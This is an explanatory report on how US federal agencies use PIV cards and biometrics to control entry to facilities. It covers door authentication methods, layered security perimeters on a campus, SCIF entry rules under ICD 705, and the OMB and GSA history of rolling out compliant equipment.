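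SM-AUTH uses secure messaging, an optional encrypted channel between card and reader. To open the channel, the card uses a dedicated private key to agree on temporary encryption keys with the system. Opening the channel also authenticates the card if the system validates the certificate for that private key. FIPS 201-3 introduced the method for doors, and Biometric Update reported in July 2024 that NIST had added it to the detailed card specification as an optional one-factor check.

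| | PKI-CAK | SYM-CAK | SM-AUTH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card feature | Mandatory | Optional | Optional |
| Lasting secret in the door system | None | A copy of each card's key | None |
| Detects a revoked card | Yes | No | No |
| NIST's description of resistance to forgery | "Highly resistant" | "Resistant" | "Resistant" |
| Status in FIPS 201-3 | Current | Deprecated | Current |

The revocation gap in SM-AUTH probably arises because NIST's rules on revocation lists and OCSP cover the card's other certificates but not the one for secure messaging. A system could fill the gap by also checking the status of the Card Authentication certificate, as Ferraiolo and colleagues suggest for SYM-CAK. Even then, a door that must admit cardholders from any agency would need PKI-CAK for cards without the optional secure messaging key.

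PKI-CAK can also serve people who do not have a PIV card with them. Agencies do not have to issue one to someone they employ for six months or less, and permanent staff sometimes leave their cards at home. Ferraiolo and colleagues recommend temporary smart-card badges that work with the same readers. In 2023 the General Services Administration published *Functional Requirements and Test Cases for Physical Access Control Systems Alternative Authenticators*, which covers door systems that accept tokens other than PIV cards. Its first draft relied only on the Card Authentication key and the contactless interface.

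### What a successful check proves

When all six steps succeed, the system has strong evidence that a genuine card is at the reader and that its issuer had not revoked it as of the latest status information. The access list also shows that this card is allowed to open this door.

The check does not show who is holding the card. NIST says PKI-CAK has "low resistance" to someone other than the owner using an unaltered card. If the chemist lends her card to a colleague, the door opens and the log records the entry as the chemist's. Detecting this requires a PIN or a biometric comparison, which the next section covers.

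The check also doesn't show how many people enter. The chemist's card releases the lock once, but two people can walk through before the door closes. A site that needs one entry per card has to use something like a turnstile.

The result is also only as reliable as the equipment. NIST warns that a badly designed or implemented system may achieve less assurance than the method's rating, and that FIPS 201 does not fully specify matters such as the equipment's physical protection. A faulty controller that ignores failed signatures will open the door for a partial clone, and the chemist will notice nothing wrong when she uses her own card.

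## A high-security campus: how many proofs of identity each perimeter needs

PKI-CAK proves that a genuine card is at the reader. That may be enough at the front gate of a federal campus, but not at a server hall inside. Ferraiolo and colleagues use such a campus as an example. A person crosses several perimeters to reach the most sensitive room, and each one can add to what the earlier ones proved. They place the campus at Facility Security Level (FSL) IV or V, the top two levels of the scale that civilian agencies use to rate facility risk.

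### How a facility gets its level

*The Risk Management Process* (2024), the Interagency Security Committee's standard, scores a facility from one to four points on each of five factors. The committee is part of the Department of Homeland Security, and the standard covers all nonmilitary federal facilities, according to *Risk Management Process*, the web page where the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes it.

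| Factor | Example that scores 1 | Example that scores 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission criticality | A county agricultural office | The White House, or a site that stores Top Secret information |
| Symbolism | A small office in a leased commercial building | A Smithsonian museum |
| Population | Fewer than 100 people | More than 750 people, or any site with a child-care center |
| Size | Up to 10,000 square feet | More than 250,000 square feet |
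| Threat to the agencies there | A government warehouse with little public contact | A criminal court |

A total of 5 to 7 points gives Level I, 8 to 12 gives Level II, 13 to 17 gives Level III, and 18 to 20 gives Level IV. The agency can then raise or lower the level by one for circumstances the factors don't cover, such as a very short stay in the building.

Each agency decides which of its facilities are Level V, since no score assigns that level. The committee suggests considering Level V for a facility that scores "high" on mission criticality or symbolism and is unique or nearly so.

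A small laboratory shows why the committee left that decision open. Suppose it holds material that could cause many deaths if stolen (4 points), looks like any other office (1), has 150 people (2) in 80,000 square feet (2), and rarely deals with the public (1). Its 10 points put it at Level II, and the one-level adjustment can raise it only to Level III. The agency can still declare it Level V if it is the only such laboratory in the country.

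The agencies that occupy a facility make the final decision, after consulting its owner or leasing authority and the organization responsible for its security. According to the Interagency Security Committee's *How to Conduct a Facility Security Committee* (2025), agencies in a shared building decide through a Facility Security Committee, where each rent-paying federal tenant has one representative with one weighted vote. The tenants must also pay for the protection, which gives them a reason to score the facility low. If the security organization and the owner disagree with them, one of the Interagency Security Committee's regional advisors can step in, and senior officials settle any remaining dispute.

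A campus with one tenant can have a single security level for the whole site. Agencies that share a campus can rate each building separately or agree on one level based on the highest score any tenant receives on each factor.

### Why the level does not choose the method

Ferraiolo and colleagues reject any simple conversion from a facility's security level to the checks needed at each door, because the level describes the whole facility and a door protects only what is behind it. A Level I campus may need extra perimeters around one room that holds something valuable. A building may be rated Level III because many people work in it, even though it holds nothing of high value. At a Level V site, every entrance may need the strongest checks except the public door of the visitor center.

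Two of the five factors, population and size, matter a great deal in planning against a bomb but much less in deciding who may enter a server hall, because they are poor guides to what a particular room holds.

The level does affect whether a site has an electronic system. For a building with a single federal tenant, Ferraiolo and colleagues accept that an agency may go without one at Levels I and II, but recommend one at Level III and above.

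In the 2024 edition, each level corresponds to a baseline set of security measures, but the baseline applies only until the security organization has assessed the site's risks. After that, the assessment determines what the site needs. Security organizations repeat the assessment every five years at Levels I and II and every three years at the higher levels. The committee restricts its list of specific measures to official use, so outsiders cannot compare its requirements for doors with NIST's.

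### Controlled, Limited and Exclusion areas

Ferraiolo and colleagues choose the authentication method by the type of area behind the door. Everything outside the first checkpoint is Unrestricted. Inside it, they define three types of area, which correspond roughly to whether losing the assets there would have a low, moderate or high impact.

| Area | Who typically may enter | Minimum factors |
|---|---|---|
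| Controlled | Anyone with the right affiliation, such as all of an agency's employees and contractors | 1 |
| Limited | Members of a group or people in a role, such as one division's staff | 2 |
| Exclusion | People whom the agency has authorized individually | 3 |

On the example campus, the gate leads into a Controlled area with the headquarters, administrative buildings and facility services. A second access point leads into a Limited area with laboratories, and a third leads into an Exclusion area that holds a trade secret. The strictest check is not used across the whole campus because it would hamper ordinary work.

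An agency may also divide an area into rooms with different access lists. One factor can be enough to move between rooms in the same Controlled or Limited area, but a door between rooms in the same Exclusion area should still require at least two.

### What each method proves

PKI-CAK supplies one factor, something you have. The methods for the inner perimeters bring in the PIN, the holder's body or both.

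**PKI-AUTH** follows the same steps as PKI-CAK but uses the PIV Authentication key, so the chemist has to enter her PIN before the card will sign the challenge. A valid signature shows that the genuine card is present and that someone has just unlocked it. This counts as two factors: the card is something she has, and the PIN is something she knows. If her card can compare fingerprints on the card, she can unlock it with a finger instead of the PIN, and the second factor becomes something she is.

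**BIO** compares a live finger or iris with the record on the card. The system first reads a signed record, usually the CHUID, to confirm that the card has not expired. The chemist then types her PIN, and the card releases her fingerprint record. The system verifies the issuer's signature on the fingerprint record, compares the record with the finger on the sensor, and confirms that both records came from the same card.

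BIO counts as only one factor because it doesn't require the card to use a private key, so the system cannot distinguish a genuine card from a fake one that holds a copied fingerprint record. The PIN doesn't count because the card itself checks it and reports the result, and a fake card could accept any PIN. The system verifies only that the finger matches a record that an issuer signed, which is a "something you are" factor.

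The PIN still helps against a thief with the chemist's genuine card, who would need both her PIN and her finger to pass. This is why NIST credits BIO with "strong resistance" to use by someone other than the owner. The factor count is lower because the card could be fake.

**BIO-A** follows the same steps while an attendant watches. Ferraiolo and colleagues count it as two factors, something you have and something you are, because the attendant makes it less likely that someone is using a fake card. The attendant can also notice a false finger or tampering with the reader. The system still has no independent evidence about the PIN.

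BIO-A's extra factor is weaker than PKI-AUTH's because it depends on the attendant's diligence, as a guard's inspection of badges does.

In **OCC-AUTH**, the reader sends the card a template of the live fingerprint over an encrypted channel, and the card compares it with a stored template that it never releases. The system authenticates the card while setting up the channel, and the card's response includes a code that the system can verify. The chemist proves something she has and something she is without entering a PIN or inserting the card. However, on-card comparison and the encrypted channel are both optional card features.

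| Method | Have | Know | Are | Factors | Detects a revoked card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKI-CAK | Yes | | | 1 | Yes |
| BIO | | | Yes | 1 | No |
| BIO-A | Yes | | Yes | 2 | No |
| OCC-AUTH | Yes | | Yes | 2 | No |
| PKI-AUTH with PIN | Yes | Yes | | 2 | Yes |
| PKI-CAK and BIO at one door | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 | Yes |

In the last row, the PIN counts because PKI-CAK has shown that the card is genuine, so the system can trust the card's PIN check. Both checks must use the same interface, so in practice the holder inserts the card in a slot.

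As with SYM-CAK, an agency can reduce the revocation gap in the biometric methods by also checking the status of one of the card's authentication certificates.

### A route to the server hall

Suppose the chemist works on such a campus and needs to enter a server hall that holds her laboratory's data. The agency has made the hall an Exclusion area. To reach it, she must pass through the Controlled area behind the gate and then through a Limited area.

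| Perimeter | Method | Factors proved there | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, into the Controlled area | PKI-CAK | Have | Have |
| Building, into the Limited area | BIO | Are | Have, are |
| Hall, into the Exclusion area | PKI-AUTH with PIN | Have, know | Have, are, know |

At the gate, a cardholder only holds her card to the reader. At the building, she inserts the card, types her PIN and gives a fingerprint. At the hall, she inserts the card and types the PIN again. The PIN counts as a proof of identity at the hall but not at the building, because at the hall the card must produce a valid signature with its PIV Authentication key, which it can do only after accepting the PIN.

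Each perimeter meets its own minimum, and by the time she reaches the hall she has proved all three factors. Counting factors already proved at an outer perimeter is called authentication in context. With it, people at the gate don't have to scan a fingerprint that only the inner areas need.

A thief who has her card and has watched her type the PIN can open the gate with the card until someone blocks it. The thief can't enter the building because the fingerprint doesn't match. If the thief got around that check, two factors, the card and the PIN, would be enough to open the hall, so the hall relies on the building's fingerprint check.

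PKI-CAK and BIO count as three factors when a single door performs both, but only two when the gate performs one and the building performs the other. This is presumably because someone could present a different card at the building. The gate's check shows that a genuine card was there a few minutes earlier, but not that the card now accepting the PIN is genuine.

### When two checks add up to two factors

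Using PKI-CAK at one perimeter and PKI-AUTH at the next gives two factors, not three. PKI-CAK proves that the person has the card, and PKI-AUTH proves that the person has the card and knows the PIN. Checking for the card a second time adds no factor, even with a different key, because both keys are on the same card. A thief with the card and the PIN passes both tests.

This matters if the agency uses PKI-AUTH instead of BIO at the building. The chemist has then proved "have" and "know" before she reaches the hall, where something she is must still be checked. Unattended BIO would supply that third factor, but Ferraiolo and colleagues also recommend checking at least two factors at the door to an Exclusion area. The table shows the results of several combinations when the gate uses PKI-CAK.

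| Building | Hall | Total at the hall | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIO | PKI-AUTH with PIN | Have, are, know | Yes |
| BIO | BIO-A | Have, are | No, the PIN is missing |
| PKI-AUTH with PIN | PKI-AUTH with PIN | Have, know | No, the biometric is missing |
| PKI-AUTH with PIN | BIO | Have, know, are | No, the hall checks only one factor |
| PKI-AUTH with PIN | BIO-A or OCC-AUTH | Have, know, are | Yes |
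| PKI-AUTH with PIN | PKI-CAK and BIO | Have, know, are | Yes |

Of the options that work after PKI-AUTH, BIO-A needs an attendant whenever people use the hall, and OCC-AUTH excludes cards without the optional features. PKI-CAK combined with BIO needs neither an attendant nor those features. It also proves all three factors at the hall's own door, so a failure at the building does less damage. This combination seems the best choice for an unattended hall that must accept cards from several agencies, although it is slower than a card and a PIN.

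The order of the checks can matter too, even when both orders verify something the cardholder has and something the cardholder is. PKI-CAK at the gate and BIO at the building is acceptable, but the reverse is not, because Ferraiolo and colleagues call for at least "high" confidence at the door to a Limited area, and PKI-CAK gives only "some" on their scale.

If the server hall also has a loading entrance that opens directly onto the Controlled area, people who use it bypass the building's fingerprint reader. They have passed only the PKI-CAK check at the gate, so the loading entrance has to check all three factors itself.

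### Making sure the earlier checks happened

The running total is valid only if the person at the hall passed the outer checks. Someone could have followed a colleague into the building, either unnoticed or because the colleague held the door. Ferraiolo and colleagues call this tailgating and piggybacking, and they allow authentication in context only where the agency has reduced the risk of both. They describe two ways to do so.

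The original 2008 guidance relied on the system's memory. The 2018 revision added physical barriers as an alternative, such as a turnstile that lets one person through after each successful check.

The other is for the system to record recent entries. When the chemist presents her card at the hall, the system checks for a record that she passed the building's reader and keeps the door locked if there is none. The door would therefore stay locked for a thief who stole her card and followed someone into the building, unless the chemist had entered the building herself that day.

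That exception is a weakness. The system ties the record to the chemist's identifier and cannot detect whether the person now holding her card is the one who gave the fingerprint. If she passes the building's reader at 08:00 and a tailgater takes her card from her desk at 10:00, the tailgater could use that record and her PIN to open the hall. A turnstile at the building would probably have kept the tailgater out, so a site with a very sensitive hall has good reason to use both measures, or to check all three factors at the hall.

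The system also needs a limit on how long an entry counts as recent. Ferraiolo and colleagues define this as the period in which it is reasonable to believe that the person has not left the area. If the building has no exit readers, the system has no record of whether the chemist went home at noon. A short limit makes her return to the building's reader during a long day, while a long one can still count her entry as recent after she has left. Rigorous versions of this check have historically needed exit tracking and person-traps, small enclosures that hold one person between two doors, but Ferraiolo and colleagues think partial versions still have significant value.

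A door can count factors checked at an earlier perimeter only if the two doors share records of those checks. On a campus where several agencies run separate systems, the hall's system needs a link to the system that controls the gate. In a building with private tenants, a federal agency may install its own system if the landlord's cannot meet its needs. Checks at the building entrance then don't count toward the total, so the agency's own doors have to check every factor.

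### People without usable fingerprints

Issuers cannot get usable fingerprints from everyone. If a person's prints are too poor, their card still has a fingerprint record, but the record contains no ridge details to compare. BIO always fails for that person, so a site with fingerprint readers needs another method. NIST and Ferraiolo et al. both recommend PKI-AUTH.

That substitute causes a problem on the route to the server hall. If the chemist cannot give a fingerprint and uses PKI-AUTH at the building, she reaches the hall with two factors, "have" and "know". Using PKI-AUTH again at the hall does not add a third factor.

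An iris comparison would supply the missing factor, but iris images are optional on the card. Every current card must carry a facial image, which NIST includes among the records that can support a biometric comparison. The hall would need suitable equipment for either comparison. Without it, the agency must either keep an authorized employee out or make an exception to its three-factor rule. Ferraiolo and colleagues note only that an agency's policy may require additional checks. An agency should decide how to handle these cases before it buys readers, because a fingerprint-only design will exclude some people from its most sensitive rooms.

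Fingerprint readers also have to resist deception and tampering. Ferraiolo and colleagues report that some readers accept artificial fingers and that others give fairly easy access to their internal wiring. They want readers with a proven ability to reject artificial fingers, especially at Limited and Exclusion areas, and physical protection for any unattended reader that the public can reach.

### Forgotten cards, temporary badges and visitors

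If the chemist leaves her card at home, the agency may give her a temporary badge for the day. FIPS 201-3 sets no requirements for such badges. A 2005 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget requires them to be visually and electronically distinguishable from PIV cards.

Ferraiolo and colleagues suggest making the badges on site for speed, giving each one a unique identifier, and comparing the cost and security of disposable and reusable designs. They also ask agencies to consider whether a contactless-only badge is suitable. On the campus, such a badge could open the gate through PKI-CAK but could not pass the building's BIO check or the hall's PKI-AUTH check, which need the card's contact interface or the optional protected radio channel.

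That limit seems appropriate. The agency may know the chemist well, but a badge issued in a few minutes at the front desk is weak evidence of identity for an Exclusion area. She could send a colleague to the hall, or the agency could let a colleague escort her. If the agency wants temporary badges to open the hall, it has to design a process that supplies all three factors, because the PIV guidance does not provide one.

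The example campus has a visitor registration point beside the gate. The campus can register the PIV cards of visitors from other federal agencies and use the same methods for them as for its own staff.

A visitor from a company may have a PIV-Interoperable (PIV-I) card, which follows the same technical standards but can come from a non-federal issuer. The FASC-N on a PIV-I card may not be unique, so the access list should identify the card by its card UUID. Ferraiolo and colleagues exclude other credentials from their guidance, so the host agency has to write its own rules for identifying and supervising visitors who have neither a PIV nor a PIV-I card.

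Ferraiolo and colleagues ask agencies to consider federal emergency responders when designating areas as Controlled, Limited or Exclusion, so that doors can authenticate responders electronically during a disaster. Otherwise, a responder might first need to enter the server hall after the people who manage its access list have left the building.

### How FIPS 201-3 changed the ratings

The 2018 guidance and the 2022 standard use some of the same words for different levels of confidence. The 2018 guidance, by Ferraiolo and colleagues, follows the FIPS 201-2 scale of "little or no", "some", "high" and "very high". It calls for "high" confidence at a Limited area and "very high" confidence at an Exclusion area.

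In FIPS 201-3, NIST dropped "very high" from its ratings for authentication at doors and added "medium". BIO is now rated "medium", BIO-A, OCC-AUTH and PKI-AUTH are rated "high", and PKI-CAK remains at "some". The revision also removed references to an older federal authentication policy that the Office of Management and Budget had rescinded.

Combining the two documents literally gives strange results. No single method reaches the "very high" confidence that the 2018 guidance calls for in an Exclusion area. BIO, now "medium", also seems to fall short of the "high" confidence needed for a Limited area, although the 2018 guidance expressly allows it there after PKI-CAK. The most likely explanation is that NIST moved the upper labels down a step without intending to change which areas each method suits.

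This confusion does not affect the factor counts. NIST still refers readers of FIPS 201-3 to the 2018 guidance for how many factors each method supplies and each area needs, so the route to the server hall remains valid.

Other differences affect the choice of equipment:

- The 2018 guidance still recommends SYM-CAK as one of the options for Controlled areas, and its tables of permitted combinations do not include SM-AUTH.
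- The 2018 guidance describes BIO with fingerprints or irises, while the wording of FIPS 201-3 also covers the facial image.
- The 2018 attendant watches the card, the PIN entry and the biometric scan. FIPS 201-3 mentions only the scan, although the second factor in BIO-A depends on the attendant noticing a fake card.

An agency that specifies "high confidence" for a door should name the document that defines the term or, better, list the authentication factors it requires. Otherwise, a supplier could offer unattended BIO under the older scale when the agency expected a two-factor method under the newer one.

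## Rooms for classified intelligence work: entry rules beyond the PIV standard

Suppose the chemist joins a project that relies on intelligence reports. The most sensitive reports contain sensitive compartmented information (SCI), classified intelligence that the government divides into separately controlled compartments. She may read those reports only in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). Fisher (2026) explains in *Modernizing the Secure Area* that modern secure areas often look like ordinary offices or laboratories, apart from the heavy doors, unusual locks and lack of personal electronics.

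The entry system is only a small part of a SCIF's protection, because the room must also resist foreign intelligence services that may try to overhear conversations through a wall or pick up the signals that computers give off.

Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2010), governs rooms for classified intelligence work. Director of National Intelligence Dennis Blair signed it in May 2010. It allows intelligence agencies to process, store, use or discuss sensitive compartmented information (SCI) only in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) that an authorized official has accredited. All SCIFs must meet the same requirements so that agencies can use each other's rooms. An agency head can waive a requirement for a documented mission need. Agencies also need a waiver to exceed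 the requirements.

### Which edition applies

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) sets out the detailed rules in its *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*. The newest edition that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence lists is version 1.5.1, issued on July 26, 2021. It added a chapter on officers from allied countries and kept the door rules of version 1.5, from March 2020.

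Some recent accounts suggest a newer standard exists. The lawyers Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025) told landlords and contractors in *Leasing SCIF Space* that a "new ICD-705" required radio shielding in walls, ceilings and doors. Fisher describes a January 2025 memorandum that required every SCIF in the United States to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028. That would have been a major change even without a new edition, because the 2010 directive let existing SCIFs keep their old standards until their next accreditation. The lawyers may have been describing this push to modernize older rooms.

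According to Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), NCSC withdrew the requirement for compliance plans on May 4, 2026. The real-estate firm, which has a commercial interest in new construction, says that version 1.5.1 remains in force and that NCSC expects to issue a revision that could affect existing rooms.

Contractors had already complained about uneven rules. At a November 2024 meeting of NISPPAC (2024), an advisory committee on industrial security, Kathy Andrews of Northrop Grumman pointed to the lack of a government-wide policy for implementing ICD 705. Implementation depends largely on the Accrediting Official, who approves each SCIF for its agency. NCSC also warns that manufacturers may inaccurately claim to have built a mobile or prefabricated room to SCIF standards. In *Pentagon kicks off pursuit of mobile SCIFs to aid defense companies*, Harper (2026) reported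 in September that the Defense Department plans to produce about 50 mobile SCIFs to help defense companies. The department will have to deal with inaccurate claims if it carries out that plan.

### Clearance and need to know

The chemist's PIV card shows that her agency at least began a background investigation, but not that she may see SCI. A separate directive, ICD 704, governs eligibility for SCI (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2008). Once the government has approved and briefed her, she is "SCI-indoctrinated" and can enter a SCIF without an escort if she is also authorized for that room.

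She still needs a reason to see each kind of information, called a need to know. A SCIF can contain compartmented areas, which separate people working on different programs. In the type of area that stores compartmented material, NCSC requires everyone with unrestricted access to be formally briefed on every compartment kept there. The chemist could therefore be allowed into the SCIF but not into a compartmented area inside it.

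In the chapter on allied officers, NCSC forbids a British liaison officer unescorted access to any SCIF space containing information that the United States does not release to Britain, even if the officer holds a clearance equivalent to Top Secret.

### Two of three proofs at the door

NCSC's ideal form of access control is an indoctrinated person at the entrance who recognizes everyone entering. NIST has little confidence in guards who inspect badges, but recognizing a colleague is much easier than comparing a stranger with a small photograph.

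If nobody can watch the entrance continuously, an automated system must check two of these three:

- a card or badge
- a PIN of at least four random digits
- a biometric, such as a fingerprint, iris or palm print

That is one factor fewer than NIST's minimum for an Exclusion area. The Accrediting Official may even approve a mechanical or electric combination lock for a SCIF with one entrance and few users.

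An authorized person who lets someone else in must verify that the other person has access. Any button that releases the door remotely must be inside the SCIF, where the person pressing it can see everyone who enters.

### What the error rates mean

NCSC requires that an automated system have no more than a 1 in 10,000 probability of admitting an unauthorized person and no more than a 1 in 1,000 probability of rejecting an authorized one. Manufacturers must certify in writing that their systems meet both limits.

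Suppose 200 people work in a SCIF and each enters five times a day. A system that only just meets the limit would wrongly reject one of those 1,000 entries a day on average, or about 250 in a year of 250 working days. Most people could try again, but the rejections would probably not be spread evenly, and someone with worn fingerprints might account for many of them.

The false acceptance limit does not apply to those 1,000 entries, because everyone making them has permission. If one person without permission also tried the door each working day, perhaps by mistake, a system with a false acceptance rate of 1 in 10,000 would admit such a person about once every 40 years.

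Two scans of the same finger are never identical, so a biometric system accepts any pair that is similar enough. If the manufacturer requires a closer match, the system admits fewer strangers but rejects more staff. NCSC tolerates ten times as many false rejections as false acceptances, which is sensible because a rejected employee usually loses only a few moments.

The PIN rule gives the same figure. Four digits allow 10,000 PINs, so a thief with a stolen card has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing a random one on the first try. A second, different guess raises the total chance to 1 in 5,000. NCSC's access control chapter does not specify whether the limit applies to each attempt or to each person, and it sets no maximum number of attempts, so a buyer should ask the manufacturer what it assumed.

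A PIV card's PIN does better on this measure. If the PIN is six random digits and the thief gets at most ten tries, the chance of guessing it is no more than 1 in 100,000.

Error rates are also a poor measure of how well a sensor resists deliberate deception. ISO/IEC 19795-5, an international standard for testing biometric doors, covers error rates and transaction times but not security vulnerabilities, according to iTeh Standards. A site therefore needs separate evidence that a sensor rejects artificial fingers.

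### The controller, the wiring and the administrators

NCSC requires the site to fasten readers and keypads outside the SCIF to a fixed structure and protect them against tampering. The electrical components and their wiring must be accessible only from inside the SCIF. Equipment that holds the access control software must be in the SCIF or in an area controlled at the Secret level.

Data traveling to or from equipment outside the SCIF must have certified AES encryption. If that is not feasible, the Accrediting Official can approve another way to protect the line. An agency that reuses old badge-reader cable would probably need this approval, because traditional Wiegand connections do not encrypt card numbers.

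The system's administrators must be SCI-indoctrinated, because anyone who can add a name to the access list can in effect open the door. Only the indoctrinated staff responsible for the system may see its stored PINs and authentication data. They must remove a person's access when that person transfers or leaves, or when the government suspends their approval. After removing someone, the site keeps that person's records for two years.

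### Where a PIV card fits

NCSC's rules for networked alarm systems let staff log in to the alarm computers with a PIV card or Common Access Card, using two-factor certificate authentication, instead of a password of at least 12 characters that they change every six months. The access control chapter requires only a "badge or card" without specifying a type.

A PIV card could therefore be used at the door if the Accrediting Official approves the system. PKI-CAK would give stronger evidence that the card is genuine than the chapter requires, because NCSC does not specify how to authenticate a card.

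It is less clear whether PKI-AUTH alone would satisfy the two-proof rule. It checks both the card and a PIN, but the card's chip verifies the PIN. NCSC's recordkeeping rules are written for access systems that assign and store PINs themselves. NCSC also requires PINs to be random digits with no connection to the user, so a cardholder could not choose her birthday. A site could avoid the question by combining PKI-CAK with a PIN or biometric that its own system manages.

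PIV revocation may take 18 hours, which is too slow for a lost card. NCSC requires people to report a lost card immediately and requires the site to mark it "no access" in its own system.

### When the last person leaves

NCSC forbids sites from relying on the access control system to secure an unoccupied SCIF. The last person out must arm the intrusion alarm and secure the room with a combination lock that meets federal specification FF-L-2740.

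If the chemist arrives first the next morning, she cannot use her PIV card in place of the lock's combination. Once inside, she has at most 30 seconds to disarm the alarm, and the site must keep a record of who disarmed it. The card reader can then control entry for the rest of the day. The security officer should normally change the combination when someone who knows it no longer needs it.

A switch and a motion sensor protect each perimeter door, and the alarm system must have 24 hours of backup power. Twice a year, testers walk through the room four steps at a time, and the alarm must detect their movement in at least three of every four consecutive trials. Each separately controlled part of the system may have no more than one false alarm every 30 days. If the alarm system fails, indoctrinated staff must occupy the room until the system works again, or guards must watch the perimeter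 continuously.

The required response time depends on how staff store SCI. In closed storage, they lock it in approved containers when they are not using it. In open storage, they may leave it out. It also depends on whether the SCIF has outer layers of protection, such as a fenced compound with controlled gates. These are the requirements inside the United States:

| Storage | Outer layers | Suggested wall | Maximum response time |
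|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Not required | Three layers of gypsum board | 15 minutes |
| Open | Yes | Three layers of gypsum board | 15 minutes |
| Open | No | The same, reinforced with steel mesh or plywood | 5 minutes |

In its rules for SCIFs abroad, NCSC uses the reinforced walls to provide five minutes of protection against forced entry. The response time in the last row is also five minutes, so the wall should delay an intruder for about as long as guards take to arrive.

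If the chemist's campus checks PIV cards at the gate and the building entrance, the Accrediting Official may accept those controls as outer layers of security and allow the longer response time.

Guards who respond to an alarm protect the room until an indoctrinated person arrives to inspect it and reset the system, normally within 60 minutes. The operators who monitor the alarm need only be eligible for a Secret clearance, so they may not be allowed to see what is inside.

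The walls of an ordinary SCIF must also block enough sound that someone outside may faintly hear loud speech but cannot understand it. A government specialist in electronic emissions decides whether the room also needs radio shielding.

### Phones and other devices

An authorized employee can pass every check at the door with a recording device in her pocket. NCSC sorts portable electronics by risk:

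- **Low risk:** devices that cannot record or transmit, such as calculators and receive-only radios. The Accrediting Official may allow these without further precautions.
- **Medium risk:** devices whose recording or transmitting features someone can physically disable. Examples include tablets and voice-only cell phones.
- **High risk:** devices that need more complex precautions or that current technology cannot make safe enough. Smartphones and Bluetooth devices belong here.

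Medium- and high-risk devices can enter only after precautions reduce the risk to low. The Accrediting Official may approve high-risk devices that are government- or contractor-owned for official business. The chemist would normally leave her own smartphone outside. If she needs a hearing aid with a wireless connection, the site must review it under a separate process that accounts for disability law.

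Some sites use electronic detectors to find phones and transmitters. A PIV reader cannot do this, because it examines only the card.

### Visitors and escorts

A visitor must show government-issued identification, such as a PIV card. The site must also verify the visitor's clearance, where possible through Scattered Castles, an intelligence community database. If it cannot verify the clearance in time, the visitor may enter with an escort but may not see or discuss classified information. The site records each visitor's name, organization, citizenship, purpose, contact and arrival time in a log, which it keeps for two years.

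NCSC requires cleared staff to escort uncleared visitors and watch them throughout the visit. The security officer decides how many escorts a group needs and briefs the escorts beforehand. A light, sign or other signal warns people in the room that an uncleared person is present, so they can cover documents and stop sensitive conversations.

In an emergency, firefighters and medics may enter without clearances. Staff escort them as far as practical, and anyone exposed to classified information signs a statement about the disclosure when feasible.

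## What federal agencies have installed since 2004

By December 2010, about 4.5 million of the government's 5.7 million employees and contractors had PIV cards. Eight years later, Coast Guard officials told auditors that none of the 1,400 facilities they secured fully met the federal rules for using those cards at doors. An agency can issue cards without changing its buildings, but checking them electronically often requires replacing equipment at each site.

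### What the Office of Management and Budget required

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees how agencies carry out President Bush's 2004 directive. Its director, Joshua Bolten (2005), set the first timetable in memorandum M-05-24, *Implementation of Homeland Security Presidential Directive (HSPD) 12*. Agencies had to begin deploying compliant systems and issuing cards to new staff by October 27, 2006. They had another year to phase in the cards and their use for everyone else.

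Bolten told agencies to choose the identity check at each door based on risk and to rely on visual inspection as little as practicable. They could buy only government-approved products. In a shared commercial building, the rules applied only to the space the agency controlled, so an agency that leased the tenth floor did not have to convert the lobby.

Agencies missed the 2007 deadline by a wide margin. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) called for more leadership from OMB in *Electronic Government* (2008), and at the end of 2010 about 1.2 million people still had no card.

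OMB tried again in February 2011 with M-11-11, *Continued Implementation of Homeland Security Presidential Directive (HSPD) 12*, which asked agencies to follow an attached plan from the Department of Homeland Security. Any new access system had to work with PIV cards before it went into service. From the start of fiscal year 2012, agencies had to upgrade their existing systems before spending development and technology-refresh money on anything else. They also had to accept other agencies' cards and verify them electronically. Only extenuating circumstances, such as a system's imminent shutdown, justified an exception.

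The spending rule addressed the right problem, because agencies had made less progress with doors than with any other use of the card, and only a handful had started to convert their systems, according to Federal News Network. Later in 2011, when agencies had issued more than 4.8 million cards, SecureIDNews' *White House demands agencies actually use PIV cards* described most of them as little more than flash badges. Agencies had made very few requests for new PIV-capable systems by early August, two months before the rule took effect.

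The current policy, *Enabling Mission Delivery through Improved Identity, Credential, and Access Management* (M-19-17; Vought, 2019), requires agencies to use PIV cards as the primary means of identifying employees and contractors at federal facilities and secured areas. Agencies must follow the Interagency Security Committee's risk standard and NIST's guidance on facility access, and accept valid cards from other agencies instead of issuing new ones. The policy also allows agencies to pilot other kinds of credentials.

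Vought rescinded M-11-11 without repeating its spending rule or setting a new deadline for converting doors. Agencies still have to convert their doors, but OMB no longer tells them to do it before other technology projects.

| Memorandum | Main effect on doors | Status |
|---|---|---|
| M-05-24 (2005) | Choose checks by risk and buy only approved products | In force |
| M-06-18 (2006) | Repeated the approved-products rule | Rescinded in 2019 |
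| M-11-11 (2011) | Upgrade existing systems before other technology spending | Rescinded in 2019 |
| M-19-17 (2019) | Use PIV cards as the primary identification and follow NIST's door guidance | In force |

M-05-24 is not on Vought's list of rescissions, and GSA's inspector general still used it as an audit standard in 2026. M-19-17 also remains current. Vought (2026) cited it as existing policy in *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* and replaced only one provision, on online services for the public.

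### How GSA tests the equipment

GSA's FIPS 201 Evaluation Program tests cards, readers and other access equipment, and GSA puts the products that pass on its Approved Products List. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's general purchasing rules, requires agencies to choose from this list when they buy such equipment.

For years, manufacturers arranged their own testing and submitted products one at a time. A reader and a controller could each pass but fail to work together. According to GAO's *Federal Building Security* (2018), agencies ran into such faults when they installed the equipment. OMB officials partly defended the early process, noting that it had specific test criteria and used NIST-certified laboratories.

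In 2013, GSA began requiring end-to-end tests, in which a laboratory assembles a complete system and tests it as an agency would use it. A card reader now has to work with the rest of the system to be approved. An approved system from any manufacturer should also accept every agency's PIV cards.

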